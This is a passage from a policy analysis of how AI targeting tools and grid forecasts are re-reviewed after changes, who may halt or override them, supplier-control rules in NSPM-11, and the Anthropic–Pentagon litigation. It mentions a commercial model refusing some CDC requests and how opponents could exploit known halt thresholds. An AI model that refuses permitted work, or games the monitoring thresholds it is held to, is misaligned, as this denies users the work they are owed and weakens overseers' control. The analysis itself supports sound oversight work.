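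The directive does not define "substantially". If engineers retrain a weapon's detector on 5,000 images of snow, every number inside the neural network may change while its design stays the same. Programme managers could disagree about whether this makes it a new algorithm. Whether the weapon needs another review also depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first approval. An approval for northern Europe in all seasons would cover snow, while one for deserts would not. An armed service that wants to avoid reviews therefore has a reason to ask for a broad approval.

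Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates altered a detector's answers on a different 2% of images, the final version would disagree with the approved one on 20%. Under the directive, the baseline for a modified weapon is the approved version, not the latest update, so these changes should count together. But someone has to keep a copy of the approved version and make the comparison.

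A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a new review, but only if an armed service or agency asks. Outsiders also have no precedents to learn from. According to Kahn, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review by 2019, and there was no evidence in March 2023 that this had changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving key terms ambiguous and still allowing waivers.

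Some flexibility is necessary, because requiring three senior signatures for every correction would leave known faults in weapons for longer. Officials could keep this flexibility but be more precise by defining "substantially" in each approval. For example, a weapon might need a new review if its answers differed from the approved version's on more than 2% of a fixed set of images, or if a commander wanted to use it in terrain or weather that the tests had not covered.

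Semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets do not need the senior review. Unless the pending update changes this, the software's owners can retrain it as often as they like without that review.

### Fast correction and full retesting

Changes too small for a senior review still need testing. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the directive requires testers to check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features", a term it does not define. They must also look for new operating states, such as a mode in which a drone searches again after losing its target. The director of operational testing, whose office faces deep cuts, can order extra tests of each new state. If a change affects how the weapon switches between states, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

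The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, that tests have shown engineers can promptly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. For all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. The directive doesn't specify how many hours or days either kind of reprogramming may take.

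Engineers may be able to retrain a detector overnight but not test it that quickly. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5% in each of 30 combinations of terrain and weather. Even if the detector made no mistakes, they would need about 60 images for each combination, or 1,800 in all. They may also have to wait for snow before they can test it in snowy conditions.

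The directive doesn't specify whether the unit should use the faulty old version, the untested new version or neither in the meantime. For planned strikes, the unit should usually use the old version only where it still works, and testers should release the new version for one set of conditions at a time. An air-defence crew whose system no longer recognises incoming missiles may reasonably accept a fix after a few hours of simulation, because waiting could kill more people than a flaw in the fix.

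### Planning changes in advance

The EU's AI Act eases this conflict by letting developers plan some changes before a system enters service. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must be assessed again, even if it stays with its current user. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider specified and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial.

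The European test depends on a change's effect, so altering a single setting could meet it if the alteration made a tool miss dangerous overloads. Someone still has to judge whether the change affects compliance. CERRE recommends that regulators publish examples and, where feasible, performance thresholds. It also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, much as an armed service can ask for a broad approval. For electricity systems, the provider normally does the assessment itself, so the same company may plan a change, make it and judge the result.

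US medical-device rules add an outside check. A manufacturer can submit a change plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a new device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

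A similar plan for a military detector could let engineers add images of approved vehicle types in new weather, list the tests that each new version must pass, and forbid engineers to add new types of target. Engineers could then correct a failure in snow quickly, without a dispute over whether the correction "substantially" changed the system. Changing the detector to handle a decoy that nobody had foreseen would still require a full review.

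The European Union's rules will apply to few of the tools discussed here. They exclude military systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the rules for AI in critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in service by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some owners may therefore put off a redesign that would make their system safer.

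Draft guidelines would also exclude demand forecasts from the high-risk category if other systems handle safety, but would include software that detects anomalies in critical functions such as grid stability, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission also excludes a tool that warns the control room of an impending outage, reasoning that it is only one precaution among several and does not act by itself. This distinction is hard to follow, since an anomaly detector may also do little more than warn the control room.

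### When a supplier updates the model

A tool can change without its owner doing anything. Suppose a targeting tool summarises intelligence reports using a general-purpose language model that runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier updates the model. The old version wrote that a building "was a naval office in 2013". The new version scores better on most tests but writes more concisely, and calls the building "a naval office". An analyst who reads only the summary can no longer see that the information is old. Every headquarters that uses the tool will have the same problem on the same day.

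CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a recruitment software vendor replaces its software's underlying model and accuracy changes significantly. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated it. A grid operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Model suppliers must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and access they will give it. The amendments do not expressly require suppliers to give notice before an update.

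Under the Pentagon's directive, installing a new model in an approved autonomous weapon could count as a substantial change to its algorithms. The directive would not require a review for the same update to a tool that only recommends targets.

Owners could require by contract 90 days' notice of any new version, access to both versions during that time and the right to return to the old one. If the version number changed, staff would stop using the tool's output in decisions until the new version had passed the owner's tests. To catch unannounced changes, staff could also ask the model the same 200 questions every day. Language models can vary their answers at random, so staff would first have to measure how much the answers normally differ.

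Keeping an old version can be dangerous, because it may contain a security flaw that the supplier has already fixed. The contract should require the supplier to deliver security fixes separately from other updates where it can. If the flaw is in the model itself, the owner may have to choose between a vulnerable version and an untested one. The owner would often do better to use the fallback while testing the new version.

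### A detector that fails in snow

Suppose an army approved a missile launcher detector after testing it on images of deserts and grassland. After the first snowfall, it misses many of the army's own test vehicles. The commander bars its use on images with snow on the ground, and analysts search those images themselves. The rule should have barred that use as soon as snow fell, because the detector hadn't been tested on snow. If the detector were part of an autonomous weapon, using it in snow might also fall outside the weapon's approval, even if no one had changed the model.

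Engineers find that snow hides the outline of the launcher and retrain the detector on winter images. A separate team then tests it on images the engineers have not seen. To pass, the detector may miss at most 20 of 300 launchers in snow. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 92% of the time. But if engineers submitted ten detectors that each had a true miss rate of 10%, at least one would pass by luck about a quarter of the time, so the reviewers need to know how many earlier versions failed.

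The limit for other vehicles must be much stricter because there are far more of them. The detector may wrongly flag at most four of 1,000, which would show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1%. In an area with 9,800 trucks, even a 1% rate would put 98 drivers in danger. The images must come from many places and days so that the tests are independent. The team also repeats the desert and grassland tests to check that the detector has not become worse there. It adds images of mud and patchy snow because the thaw will bring both.

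The detector then runs for ten snowy days without influencing any decision. Analysts search the same images without seeing its results, and the test team investigates every disagreement. Because analysts can also be wrong, the team mixes in marked images of the army's own vehicles. The head of testing and the senior intelligence officer must both approve the detector's return. For the first month, a second analyst checks everything it flags in snow.

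The army should also decide in advance when to retire the detector, for example after a third trigger in six months or a second failure in snow. If a detector that was working properly caused a false alarm about once a year, three or more in six months would occur by chance in only about one of every 70 such periods. The count should carry over to new versions, because otherwise the supplier could reset it with every update.

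### A forecast that fails after data centres connect

A grid has a peak demand of 50 gigawatts, and new data centres add a steady 1.5 gigawatts over one summer. The AI demand forecast was trained on data from earlier years, so it is now about 1.5 gigawatts too low. The error is 3% at the peak and 4.3% at night, when demand falls to 35 gigawatts. The night-time error is large enough to trigger the rule that switches the control room to an older statistical forecast after three hours of errors above 3%.

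The older forecast was built on data from the same years and has the same fault, so the shift supervisor has to add the data centres' metered consumption to it by hand. To fix the AI forecast permanently, engineers could forecast the data centres separately, using their meters and their owners' plans, and retrain the AI on the remaining demand. This would be better than adding 1,500 megawatts to every hour of the AI forecast. Once the AI was retrained on recent demand, that addition would count the data centres twice and make the forecast 1,500 megawatts too high.

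The original rule lets the AI forecast return to service after a diagnosis and 24 hours with an error below 2%. This condition is too weak, because accuracy on one mild day is little evidence of accuracy in a heatwave. The repaired forecast should run in the background for 28 days, with an average error below 2%, no bias above 0.3% and no single hour wrong by more than 5%. Since the data centres have not yet been through a winter, engineers should also replay the weather of past winters with the new load added. They should also simulate a sudden disconnection like the one in Virginia in July 2024, to check that the forecast does not treat it as a lasting fall in demand.

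A senior dispatcher and an engineer who did not work on the repair should review the results. Neither the NERC standards nor the draft European guidelines require a regulator to approve them. A light review is reasonable because the operator can check the forecast every hour and, if it fails again, return to the older forecast with the data centres added.

The operator could have prevented the failure, because it knows about large new customers long before they connect. A trigger could require engineers to test the forecast with the extra load whenever a customer applies to connect more than 200 megawatts. Dispatchers would then have a corrected forecast before the data centres started to draw power.

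Repeated failures of a forecast mostly cost money, so the grid operator can allow more repair attempts than the army can. It should retire the AI forecast if three different faults activate the trigger within a year, or if the older forecast performs as well over all four seasons once the data centres are added to it. In the second case, the AI may still be working as approved, but it is no longer worth the cost of testing and repair.

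## Who has the authority to halt

Even when a trigger specifies who must halt a system, other people can make the trigger useless. Someone may have set the threshold so high that it is never reached, or a superior may order the system back on. People outside the unit can object to these decisions only if they hear about them.

### Four powers

Different people may hold different powers over a halt. For example, a targeting tool might have to stop if it misses more than 10% of the test vehicles mixed into its images. Someone has the power to set that trigger at 10% instead of 20%. A watch officer has the power to act on the trigger by switching the tool off. A general may have the power to override it and keep the tool running because troops are under fire. Whoever receives the record, perhaps an inspector or a legislator, has the power to learn that the trigger took effect.

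A commander who held all four powers could raise the limit to 20% at noon without anyone else knowing. Commanders reportedly did something similar before the strike on the school in Minab, when they bypassed warnings about old records. The public learned of this only from anonymous sources.

Several people should each be able to halt an AI tool that helps plan strikes on fixed sites, because a needless halt does little harm. If three people watch the tool and each notices a fault half the time, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, provided they don't all rely on the same evidence. If each also halts a sound tool on 1% of days, needless halts will occur on about 3% of days. In air defence, a needless halt can be deadly, so a full shutdown might require two people to agree.

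Overriding a halt should be harder than ordering one. One senior officer could be allowed to override a halt for a few hours, provided that officer sends a written reason to someone outside their command.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The case at hand, but seldom the tool's overall record | Seconds to minutes | Avoid blame for a needless halt | Superiors |
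| Commander | Several units and the wider battle | Minutes to hours | Keep the strikes going | Superiors and military law |
| Grid coordinator | A wide area of the grid | Minutes | Keep the power on | Regulators |
| Supplier | The model, and faults that other customers report | Immediate with remote access, otherwise days | Protect its contracts and reputation | Shareholders and customers |
| Independent tester | Performance in tests | Weeks to months | Find faults, but keep its own budget | Head of the department and legislators |
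| Regulator | Incidents across an industry | Months | Prevent disasters, sometimes at high cost | Government and courts |
| Legislature | Whatever others report to it | Months to years | Respond to voters | Voters |

No candidate is suited to all four powers. Operators are fast enough to act, but often cannot judge a tool's output in the time they have, so someone else should set the threshold beforehand. An independent tester is a good choice to set it because it has the data and has no stake in whether the next strike goes ahead. A legislature is too slow to halt a system in a crisis, but it can require others to report halts and overrides, and refuse to pay for a tool that keeps failing.

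The supplier's role is the most disputed. The supplier may understand the model better than anyone else, but it knows little about the battle and is not accountable to the public for the result.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, also limits suppliers' control over AI systems that US forces depend on. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify such a system.

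The government has a strong case for this. If a company switched off an air-defence system during a missile attack, people could die within minutes, and the company's staff might not know an attack was under way. A remote switch would also give hackers a way to disarm US forces. Voters can remove a president but not a software executive, and the memorandum appeals to an "unbroken chain of command" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission.

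Critics worry about cases where the supplier's objections are justified. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns about the military's use of it. The supplier may also learn of a fault before the military does. If a new version of a language model leaves dates out of its summaries, civilian customers might report the problem within hours, while an intelligence unit might not notice for weeks.

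This is a good argument for making suppliers give warnings, but a weaker one for letting them halt the tool themselves. A supplier that learns the summaries are missing dates can't tell whether a particular headquarters relies on the summaries or what would replace them. A contract could require the supplier to report any serious fault to a named official within 24 hours. The official would then have another 24 hours to halt the tool or record a reason for keeping it in use. The supplier would be told of the decision, so it would know whether the official had acted on its warning.

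The memorandum does not forbid such warnings, but it may discourage them. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A supplier that often raised concerns might fear losing its contract, even though warning about a system is different from disabling it. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

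It is also unclear whether the words "knowledge and approval" cover disabling a system or only modifying it. If they cover both, an agency could agree in advance that a supplier may stop a system under specific conditions, such as proof that an intruder has altered the model.

The same memorandum requires AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Monitoring a targeting tool's outcomes is hard, because someone has to find out whom the strikes killed. The reported cuts to Central Command's civilian casualty team therefore make its targeting tools less controllable by the White House's definition. The definition also doesn't specify who should take corrective action, or when.

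Two former officials assess the policy in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks that in practice the standard means a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". That is a good principle, but a unit still needs a threshold for judging when a system has gone wrong. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security and write the memorandum's safeguards into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the emphasis on commanders' accountability but doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to put it into practice.

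*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC is right that the new memorandum lists no such bans or practices, but the memorandum ordered agencies to produce rules for governing AI in national security systems by early September and standard testing methods by early October. These could restore some of the lost safeguards if they include thresholds and name who must act on them.

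### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The supplier clause followed a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that barred, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

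On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon formally declared the company a risk in early March and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

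Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was partly about performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. The restriction therefore resembled a rule against using a system outside tested conditions, except that a supplier had set it. The Pentagon replied that the law should set the limits and that no company should have a veto over military operations.

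The Pentagon's best evidence came from Emil Michael, the official who led the talks. He said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, the design was poor, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and its staff would lack the information to decide sensibly.

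Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, but the district court found no evidence for this. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot see the users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in contracts, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it.

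This evidence also weakens the critics' case. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model will rarely be the first to notice a fault that appears during military use. It could still discover a general weakness in the model through its own research or from other customers.

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law Hegseth cited covers sabotage by an adversary, not a dispute over contract terms. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

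A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling of 25 September. The law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch, but the judges noted that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

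The majority was right that a supplier can halt some uses without a switch, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests and the user cannot override those refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals need their own triggers, because a tool that suddenly refused a tenth of its requests during a crisis would be partly out of service.

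But replacing Anthropic would not remove this risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The government had conceded in the California case that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon will have to test each new version of any supplier's model for refusals and keep a fallback ready.

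The legal dispute continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October that a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

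The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It needed months to replace Claude even after calling the company a threat, presumably because it had no full fallback ready.

### Checks inside the Pentagon

If suppliers cannot halt a military system, the checks inside government matter more. One is the senior review of autonomous weapons, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive for urgent military need. Some form of waiver is reasonable, since a base under threat from drones might need a new defence before a review could be finished. However, the waiver lets a senior official override a safeguard when commanders are under the most pressure to take risks.

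Congress requires the Pentagon to report these waivers but has not given itself the power to block them. According to AGORA, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing one, in an unclassified notice that can have a classified annex. If the Pentagon had issued a waiver on the first day of the 38-day campaign against Iran, Congress might not have heard of it until about the final week. A better rule would require notice within 72 hours and make each waiver expire after 60 days unless the Deputy Secretary renewed it.

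The Pentagon's operational test office is another check. Its director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and also sends reports to Congress, so a programme manager cannot easily hide a bad result. By law, major weapons programmes must complete operational testing before they move beyond low-rate initial production. The office therefore has considerable influence before a weapon enters wide use, but it cannot order a unit to stop using a system already in service.

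In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. But the office's workload was likely to grow, because AI tools need repeated tests as their models, data and surroundings change. Some of its work may well have been redundant, and a smaller office can still be independent, but the further cuts in the latest budget request would make it even harder for the office to keep up with testing.

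The Pentagon also plans to combine its scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission includes working with industry to build unmanned systems rapidly, and that Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of an armed service. A single headquarters could quickly warn every unit about a faulty detector. But if it both develops drones and promotes their use, it will have a reason to keep faulty ones in service, so it should not be the only body that can set or override the triggers for halting them.

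### Binding orders on the grid

The chain of authority is clearer on the North American grid, where a reliability coordinator can issue what NERC calls an operating instruction, and the utility or power station that receives it must comply. The recipient can refuse only if compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, and it must then tell the coordinator. When the coordinator gives an instruction by telephone, the recipient repeats it back and the coordinator confirms it, so both sides know the order has arrived.

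A grid coordinator's power to issue operating instructions covers the grid's equipment, not the software behind it. A coordinator could clearly order that an AI-controlled battery hold its output steady. It is less clear that the coordinator could order a utility to stop using a faulty forecast, because an operating instruction is a command about the state of the grid. Utilities could settle this by agreeing in advance that a coordinator may order them to stop using an AI tool.

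Operators must also be willing to use their authority. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many power stations could have disconnected to protect their equipment, which might have blacked out most of the state. ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to cut off customers, knowing that people would lose heat in freezing weather. Operators who feared a lawsuit might have waited too long.

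After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits when they cut supply under approved guidelines. It also asked officials to say publicly that such cuts are not a sign of failure. Officers who halt a targeting tool because a preset trigger has been met should have similar protection from punishment. But the protection should cover the people who follow the rule, not the organisation that wrote it. In 2023, by contrast, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has sovereign immunity, which largely prevents customers from suing it, even over poor preparation.

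NERC's security standards require electric utilities to be able to see when a supplier is remotely connected to their more important control systems, and to cut the connection. When utilities buy such systems, they must also plan for suppliers to tell them about security incidents and known vulnerabilities. Much as in the proposal for military suppliers, the supplier gives warnings and the operator decides. But the standards cover security flaws, so a supplier may not report a model that is only becoming less accurate.

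A supplier's emergency stop could cause a blackout if it disconnected many large batteries at once. So the contract should require the supplier to alert the coordinator, who can have the batteries switched to simple controls a few at a time.

### Public or secret thresholds

Outsiders cannot check whether an organisation obeys a limit they have never seen. A headquarters could quietly raise its permitted error rate from 5% to 15% and still truthfully say its tool was within the limit. Public limits also let experts point out mistakes before anyone is hurt.

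If the error limit for halting a tool is public, an opponent can exploit it. Suppose a unit checks 100 of its tool's recommendations, normally finds five errors and halts the tool at 12. An opponent who knows this can try to force a halt just before an attack by using decoys to cause seven more errors, or cause only six so that the unit keeps using the faulty tool. Few opponents could control the number so precisely, but even a rough idea of the limit would help them plan.

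Grid regulation shows that a rule can be public while the limits it enforces stay secret. Anyone can read NERC's 30-minute rule, but the limits for particular lines are usually confidential because they could show an attacker where the grid is weak. NERC's auditors can check them, and NERC publishes how often operators exceed such limits. An armed force could do much the same by publishing what it measures, who must halt a tool and who can override the halt, while keeping the threshold for halting secret.

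If a military keeps its threshold for halting an AI system secret, it would need inspectors with security clearance to compare the threshold with the system's logs. They could verify compliance without helping an enemy, but the public would have to trust them, and the government they inspect must not be able to remove them easily. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Inspectors who report to Congress would be harder for a president to silence.

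Sealed criteria would guard against a unit changing its limit after seeing the results. Before using the tool, the unit would write down the limit and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing 5% to 15% would produce a different code, so inspectors could later confirm that the text was the original. The unit would have to add a long random string to the text before calculating the code, because otherwise an opponent could try every likely percentage until one matched. A tester would still have to review whether the limit was sensible, since the hash cannot show that.

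Armed forces could also publish how often they halt their tools, perhaps three months late so that an enemy could not connect a halt with a particular operation. The count alone would be hard to interpret. Ten halts in a year might mean that a tool is poor or that its monitors are strict, and zero might mean that nobody is checking. California had a similar problem when it required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a driver or the car switched off the automatic controls. Companies objected that the figures were not comparable, because they tested on different roads and used different criteria for which events to count.

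A more useful report would also give the number of outcomes that investigators verified and the number of overrides. If a headquarters reported 12 triggers, three halts and nine overrides, legislators could ask, without knowing the secret threshold, why commanders overrode nine of the 12 warnings.
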